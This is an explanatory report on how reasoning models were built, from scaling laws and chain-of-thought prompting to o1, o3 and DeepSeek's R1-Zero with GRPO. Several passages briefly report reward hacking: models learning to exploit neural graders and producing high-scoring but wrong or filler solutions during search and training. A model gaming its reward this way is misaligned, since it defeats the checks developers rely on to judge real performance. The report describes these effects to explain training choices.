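# Reasoning models, coding agents and self-improving AI: how each was achieved and whether they speed up AI progress

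## What language models could and could not do before 2024

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI made such models familiar to the public with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Three advances followed. Developers trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also built coding agents, which use tools to write software, run it and fix what fails. AI systems also began to do part of the research that produces better AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. How each advance came about is fairly well documented, but it is much harder to establish whether the three have sped up AI progress as a whole, and whether such a speed-up would lead to further speed-ups. Answering either question starts with what the models of 2022 and 2023 could and could not do.

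### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to split 16.2 billion words of text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand runs.

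Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run a huge body of text through the network and, after each batch of predictions, adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that came next in the text. The model's error is measured by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the model gave the correct token a 10% chance, the loss on that token is 2.30; at 50%, it is 0.69. The loss falls as the network learns the patterns of grammar, chemistry and Python from the text, without anyone programming them in.

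Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²³ operations.

Companies were willing to pay for runs of that size because of a regularity called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly, as a power law, with model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute if the law held that far. The returns therefore diminish, but at a predictable rate. *From Approximation to Emergence*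 (2026), a textbook, warns that the slope varies between experimental settings and treats the law only as a local empirical fit. The law has still worked well within a single company's setup. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast the final loss of GPT-4, its flagship model of March 2023, from trial runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to train a bigger network. DeepMind's researchers then trained over 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training compute because it trained on four times as much text. The resulting rule is to train on about 20 tokens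 per parameter. Developers now often exceed this ratio because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. That saving matters more when a model writes thousands of tokens per question.

### From predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fixed this in GPT-3. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the pretrained model further on these, which is called fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer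 people would prefer. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure shifted the language model towards whatever scored well.

That last step is reinforcement learning, in which a system produces an output, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The system learns from the scores, so nobody has to supply the right output. The score can come from a model of human preferences, as it does here, or from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. Developers later used such checks to train reasoning models.

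Preference fine-tuning made models easier to use but did much less for their underlying ability. It took little data, about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and some 30,000 for each later step. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after this stage on multiple-choice exams, the average scores were about equal, so most of the model's ability on such exams came from pretraining.

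### Test scores and their ceiling

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GPT-4's results show that the models of 2023 did well where broad knowledge was enough, but poorly where a solution needed a chain of steps that each depended on the last. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, up from 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam it scored near the 90th percentile of human test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored near the 10th. It reached the 99th percentile in a semifinal of the US biology olympiad. Yet on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils, it scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles. It ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, and on the practice site LeetCode it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

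*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the maximum and their scores differ by no more than statistical noise. It compared the spread among the top five models with the expected noise on 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up, because a test that separated the models of 2022 may not separate those of 2026. A comparison across the years therefore has to link many tests together or use a scale with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

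### The same computation for every token

One cause of the lopsidedness is that the network does no more computation in a single pass for a hard question than for an easy one. Each pass takes about two operations per parameter, plus a smaller amount that grows with the length of the text. Standard models of this type "expend the same amount of compute per token" (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture-of-Depths*). If one user asks for the capital of France and another asks for 317 × 482, and both want the answer straight away, the model has about the same amount of computation available for the first token of "152,794" as for "Paris".

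In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on multiplication of this kind. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT 55%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples did not teach it the general method. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more computation before the answer helps. It added meaningless "pause" tokens after the question, which gave a one-billion-parameter model extra passes before answering. When pauses were used throughout training, accuracy rose on eight of nine tasks, by 18 percentage points on one reading-comprehension test. When they were added only during fine-tuning, the gains were mixed and some scores dropped. So extra computation can help, but mostly if the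 model has learned to use it. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose by only one point, from 7.5% to 8.5%. This may be because pause tokens hold no written partial results for the model to read back and build on. Intermediate steps written out in words provide such results, as well as an extra pass for each token.

### How errors add up

The models' other weakness was long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, if the model's reliability per step is *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵗ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

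| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |

The top rows of the table are discouraging, but further down, small gains in single-step accuracy make much longer tasks feasible. Raising that accuracy from 95% to 99% makes the feasible task five times as long.

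The argument that a language model's errors compound exponentially assumes that every step fails independently with the same probability and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that a real system may break these assumptions. Experiments must determine how far it does.

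In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that was difficult only because of its length. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best model tested had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn. Earlier mistakes also led to later ones. Accuracy dropped when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason did not show this effect, and they could do more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over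 100. Dziri and colleagues had argued in 2023 that instructing a model to write out its steps could not cure the build-up of errors. They may have been right about instructing, but training models to reason did help.

The evidence is less clear for realistic work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analysed results on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Ord found that the results fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*,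 after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the rate drops as an agent gets further into a task.

That revision may be wrong. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the failure rate will appear to drop even when it is constant within each task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates plotted against task length cannot distinguish the two cases. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao also found that the models failed the same opening steps more often when the task was twice as long, partly because the longer task came with more material to read. The 36% is therefore an illustration, and nobody can yet say with confidence whether the figure for real agents is higher or lower.

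METR's staff read transcripts of failed attempts at tasks by agents built on a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by agents built on later models. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the older agents tended to repeat an action that had already failed, while the newer ones were much better at adapting to their mistakes. The assumption that one mistake ruins an attempt therefore fits the models of 2023 better than later ones.

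### Three advances and two meanings of "compounding"

Each of the three advances changed something different. Reasoning training led models to compute more before answering, by writing many more tokens with about the same computation per token. Coding agents let a model act and see the result. An agent that runs a test and reads the error message has a chance to fix a mistake that would otherwise have spoiled everything after it. Self-improvement turned this work toward AI itself. An agent may rewrite a language model's training code with the same techniques it would use on a shopping site, but the product is better AI.

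This report covers the advances in roughly the order in which they became useful in practice, but they overlapped in time. METR's agents used GPT-4, which came out before the first reasoning models, and the idea of self-improving machines dates from the 1960s.

People often say that such advances "compound", which can mean two things. One is stacking, where each advance makes the next one possible, as when agents become practical because reasoning models make fewer errors per step. The other is feedback, where better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner, so progress keeps accelerating. Tracing which advances depended on earlier ones is enough to show stacking. Because stacking can happen at a steady pace, showing feedback requires measuring the pace of progress and finding that AI's own contribution is raising it.

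METR found in 2025 that the length of task the best agents could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues show that ever smaller gains in reliability per step can produce the same exponential growth, by the arithmetic in the table above, so the trend is easy to misread as accelerating progress.

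## 2022 to mid-2024: step-by-step prompting, answer checking and repeated sampling

If a model does about the same computation for every token, having it write more tokens is one way to give it more computation for a hard problem. From 2022 to mid-2024, researchers tried this, mostly with models that companies had already trained. They prompted models to write out their working, or sampled many answers to one question and chose among them. In one early case, they trained a model on its own successful attempts. These methods raised scores, sometimes by a lot, but each reached a limit.

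### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how to get a model to write these steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. For arithmetic, the prompt contained eight questions with worked solutions, followed by the new question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they showed the working.

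Wei and colleagues also tested where the gain came from. Accuracy hardly improved when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the steps, which is consistent with the tiny effect of pause tokens on grade-school mathematics. Small models gained nothing and tended to write fluent but illogical chains. The accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4%.

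Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", added after the question. They then gave the model the question and its own reasoning, with a second prompt that asked for only the answer. A version of GPT-3 improved from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples raised the same model to 48.7%, so the phrase alone achieved most of the gain. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the phrase didn't help, and accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. A five-word phrase can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so the ability must have come from its earlier training.

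The chains were still often wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 incorrect chains from LaMDA, another Google model, and judged 46% of them almost correct, apart from a calculation error or a missing step. A model that fails because of one small mistake may well succeed on another try.

### Voting and trained graders

The model picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different chain each time. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer. This majority vote raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. It works when correct chains agree and the wrong ones give many different answers. If 20% of a model's chains reach the right answer and 30% reach the same wrong one, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Voting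 also needs answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays or most programs.

A grader can pick a correct answer that most chains missed. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had already built one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second network to predict the label. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times the size. With a smaller generator and grader, however, accuracy peaked at around 400 solutions and then fell, because having more candidates made it more likely that the grader would give a high score to a wrong one.

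Cobbe and colleagues' grader is an outcome-level reward model because it learns only from whether the final answer was right. It has to infer where a failed solution went wrong, and it also learns to approve bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a step-level, or process, reward model. Human labellers marked the steps of solutions from a fine-tuned GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong one. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The trained grader estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. One doubtful step can therefore give the whole solution a low score, as when three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.26.

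With this grader choosing among many samples, the system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Lightman and colleagues also tested the method on 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the pretraining data, with 100 sampled solutions per question. Choosing solutions with the step-level grader got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-level grader and 61.3% for majority voting. The two graders were trained on different data, so the gap between them may partly reflect that difference, but the step-level grader also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

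Human labels were expensive and did not transfer well between models. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels was easy to fool when it judged solutions from Google's PaLM 2. They suspected that these solutions differed too much from the labelled ones. Their replacement grader needed no human labels. The model completed the solution several times from each step, and the step's score was the share of completions that reached the right answer.

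Any such grader is still a neural network making predictions, and a model can learn to exploit its flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this makes step-level graders risky as the main reward in training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also contrasts these graders with programmed checks, which test whether a step is right instead of predicting it.

### Repeated sampling

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

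| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The 65% is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt, because choosing one of the ten at random gives a correct answer just 10% of the time.

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. To estimate it, they generate *N* samples for a problem, count the *C* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random draw of *k* samples contains at least one of them:

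pass@k = 1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

They then average over all the problems, which can obscure how much the success rate varies between problems. If a model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@1,000 are both 10%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended repeated sampling to as many as 10,000 attempts. They also tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects, with up to 250 attempts per issue. An open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. If every issue had been equally hard, 30 attempts would have solved 99%. The much lower actual figure shows that many issues were far too hard for the model. Repeated sampling could also save money.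 Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while a single attempt per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

The 56% counts an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer fixing a new bug often has no such tests. On MATH, no automatic checker was available to select an answer. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, the best method of choosing among the answers, by vote or by reward model, improved only from 40.5% of problems to 41.4%. Voting picks the most common answer, so it misses correct answers that are rare, and the reward model was not accurate enough to find them.

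Software tests check answers more reliably, but wrong programs can pass them. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are right and another 5% are wrong but pass. Then a third of the passing programs are wrong, and more attempts will not change that. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false passes by taking programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and running them through a much more thorough set. Weaker models had more false passes, enough that some of these models, even with unlimited retries, could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A proof checker does not have this problem, because it accepts only valid proofs.

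Brown and colleagues also found that repeated sampling did not help every model. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none.

### Spending test-time compute where it helps

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to work on a problem after training. Snell and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of it. They sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels by how often PaLM 2 solved them, and compared several strategies at each level. One strategy sampled whole solutions and kept the best. Another, beam search, used the step-level grader to drop weak partial solutions and extend the promising ones. They also fine-tuned a version of the model to revise its own answers.

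The best strategy depended on difficulty. Easy problems gained most from a series of revisions, since the first attempt was usually close to correct. Beam search helped on harder problems, but on easy ones it did worse as compute increased, because it found solutions that the grader scored highly without their being correct. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. On the hardest fifth of problems, no strategy helped much.

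Snell and colleagues matched the strategy to each problem's difficulty and got about the same accuracy as plain best-of-many sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger at equal total computation. The small model could do better on easier problems, particularly if it had few questions to answer relative to the size of its pretraining run. On the hardest problems, using the extra computation for pretraining worked better.

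Later studies found that no single strategy is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, but that the best method depended on the model, the grader and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models and found that none was best in every case.

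### Asking a model to check itself

Sampling and grading would matter less if a model could notice its own mistakes. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that language models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". Several later papers reported that models could correct their errors when simply prompted to review their answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of those gains depended on software that stopped the reviewing as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the answer. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

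*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this, reporting that models correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the software always picks the most likely token. But Huang and colleagues had already tried that combination on two models. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the score of Meta's Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The 2024 experiments covered four models and gave no error bars, so they are not enough to overturn the earlier result.

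Training improved self-correction more than prompting did. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy rose with successive revisions, but it also changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, probably because every earlier answer in its training sequences had been wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models without such training had some ability to recover from errors that researchers planted in their reasoning. But asking models to review their work did not reliably bring out that ability.

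### STaR: training on successful reasoning

A method from March 2022 had already made reasoning itself the thing to train. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, started from a set of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples. Their procedure was a loop:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Software keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer and discards the rest.
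3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Software keeps the successes and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept.
5. The improved model goes back to the first step, until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples to 72.5%. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, GPT-J improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

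The difference comes largely from how often the model succeeded at the start. STaR is a rough form of reinforcement learning in which a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the model learns nothing from failed attempts. GPT-J ended up with usable reasoning for 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions but only 28.7% of those in GSM8K, where the hints added almost nothing. The older and smaller GPT-2 could not begin improving this way even on simple addition. On multiple-choice tests, the filter also lets through some bad reasoning, because a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time.

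By 2024, correct answers were much easier to get. Llama-3-8B was not much bigger than GPT-J, but it could produce a right answer to most MATH problems within 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its chains of thought that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found that over 90% were sound, so checking only the final answer would have kept mostly good reasoning. The base models behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the first prominent reasoning models, were larger than Llama-3-8B.

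## September 2024 to early 2025: models trained to reason

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write long chains of thought that end in right answers, whereas earlier methods had mostly tried to get more out of models that were already trained. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on competition mathematics, and published its method. OpenAI had explained little of its own, so most public knowledge of how this training works comes from R1.

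### o1 and two uses for extra compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, has two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in the first chart, and with the compute the trained model uses on each problem in the second. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute, much as in pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* warned that the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute. The charts therefore don't show how much longer the model would have to think to match the gain from a given amount of extra training.

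OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| GPQA physics questions | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% |
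| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 89th |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The largest gains came in mathematics, physics and programming, where solutions take many steps that depend on one another. Biology and the broad-knowledge test MMLU improved much less, though MMLU also had little room left to improve. On GPQA Diamond, o1 outscored PhD experts OpenAI had recruited, but the company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. In blind comparisons, people did not prefer the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o on some language tasks. The research group Epoch AI later found the same unevenness. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it reported fairly strong evidence of a very large gain on some benchmarks but called its estimates highly uncertain.

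Sampling many answers and grading them still helped o1. It reached 93% accuracy on AIME problems when OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function.

### o3 and the price of a high score

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two testers scored 97% and 98% on the benchmark's private tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

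ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives a score of 75.7% with six samples per task, at an estimated $26 per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 per task. A person would do a task for roughly $5. The o3 costs are rough, because ARC Prize worked them out from the prices of other OpenAI models and revised them twice. On the day the result came out, Willison (2024) noted that ARC Prize had given no cost for the larger run, only that it took about 172 times the compute.

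The extra compute went into more samples rather than longer chains of thought, since both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample. The larger run failed 12.5% of tasks, compared with 24.3% for the smaller one.

OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks. ARC Prize could not tell how much that training mattered, because it had no version without it to compare. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reports that it scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium. The 87.5% therefore shows what OpenAI could do at great expense in late 2024, with a system it did not release to customers.

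### What OpenAI disclosed and what others inferred

OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and that accuracy rose with more compute both in training and in answering. The announcement leaves out the algorithm, the reward, the problems used for training and the amount of compute. OpenAI hid the raw chains from users and showed them a summary written by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains for signs of misbehaviour.

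Outsiders guessed at the missing details. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize inferred that OpenAI generated many synthetic chains of thought and used them in the reinforcement learning. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, speculated that o3 searched many possible chains while a second model evaluated them. He also thought that o3 relied on chains that human experts had written or labelled, and he credited the jump in scores to a new architecture.

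DeepSeek's results a month later made it less likely that these guesses explained o1's performance. R1 matched o1 on the AIME without a separate search procedure. It has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that scored half as high. An experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, came close to o1's score without any human-written chains of thought in its reinforcement learning. OpenAI may still have done any of these things, since DeepSeek's results show only that they weren't needed to reach about that score.

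### R1-Zero: learning from automatic checks

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The company began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. To make R1-Zero, it skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers. Its researchers suspected that such answers would hold the model back, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to a solution. The prompt required only reasoning between one pair of markers, followed by an answer between another.

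R1-Zero learned from a verifiable reward, a training signal computed by an automatic check. For mathematics, software compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the code against test cases. The science questions were multiple choice. Answers that used the markers correctly earned a second reward of equal weight. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning.

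This limited what the model could train on. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including the step-level graders of 2023, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

### How GRPO turns scores into learning

The rewards say which answers were right, and an algorithm has to turn them into changes to the model. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, GRPO works as follows:

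1. The current model writes a group of answers. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question.
2. Software gives each answer *i* a reward, *rᵢ*.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

   *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Clipping and a penalty for drift restrain the change.

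Suppose a model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and leaving aside the reward for format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive and six negative advantages add up to zero.

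| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare right answer to a hard question and strongly discourages a rare wrong answer to an easy one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. The formula then divides zero by zero, so *AgentMath* (2025), which also uses GRPO, adds a small constant to the denominator to make each advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

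Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes sound steps in failed answers less likely and blunders in successful answers more likely. Training still works because, over millions of answers, sound steps appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones.

Clipping is necessary because DeepSeek used each batch of answers for several updates. It sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 parts, with one update for each. By the last update, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO tracks this with a ratio, *ρᵢ*, the probability that the updated model gives to answer *i* divided by the probability that the original one gave it. The algorithm then maximises the group average of

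min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*) − *βD*

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. In the example, if *ε* is 0.2, a correct answer's first term grows until the answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, then stays at about 2.08, so there is no incentive to make the answer even more likely. For a wrong answer, the incentive to make it less likely stops once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the original.

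The last term penalises drift from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model. If *s* is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, then *D* = *s* − ln *s* − 1. *D* is zero when the two probabilities are equal and rises as they move apart in either direction. The weight *β* was only 0.001 for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run. Clipping was also loose in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, where *ε* was 10. This lets an answer become 11 times as likely and sets no effective lower limit. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* drop the drift penalty to encourage exploration.

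GRPO's main advantage over the older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is that it needs less compute and memory. PPO trains a second network of about the same size to predict the reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is particularly hard for long chains of reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. In DeepSeek's own comparison on the MATH benchmark, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO. In October 2026 researchers were still using GRPO as a baseline for new methods, as in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026).

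### What changed as R1-Zero trained

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% with majority voting. It solved the easier MATH problems reliably early in training, while its accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

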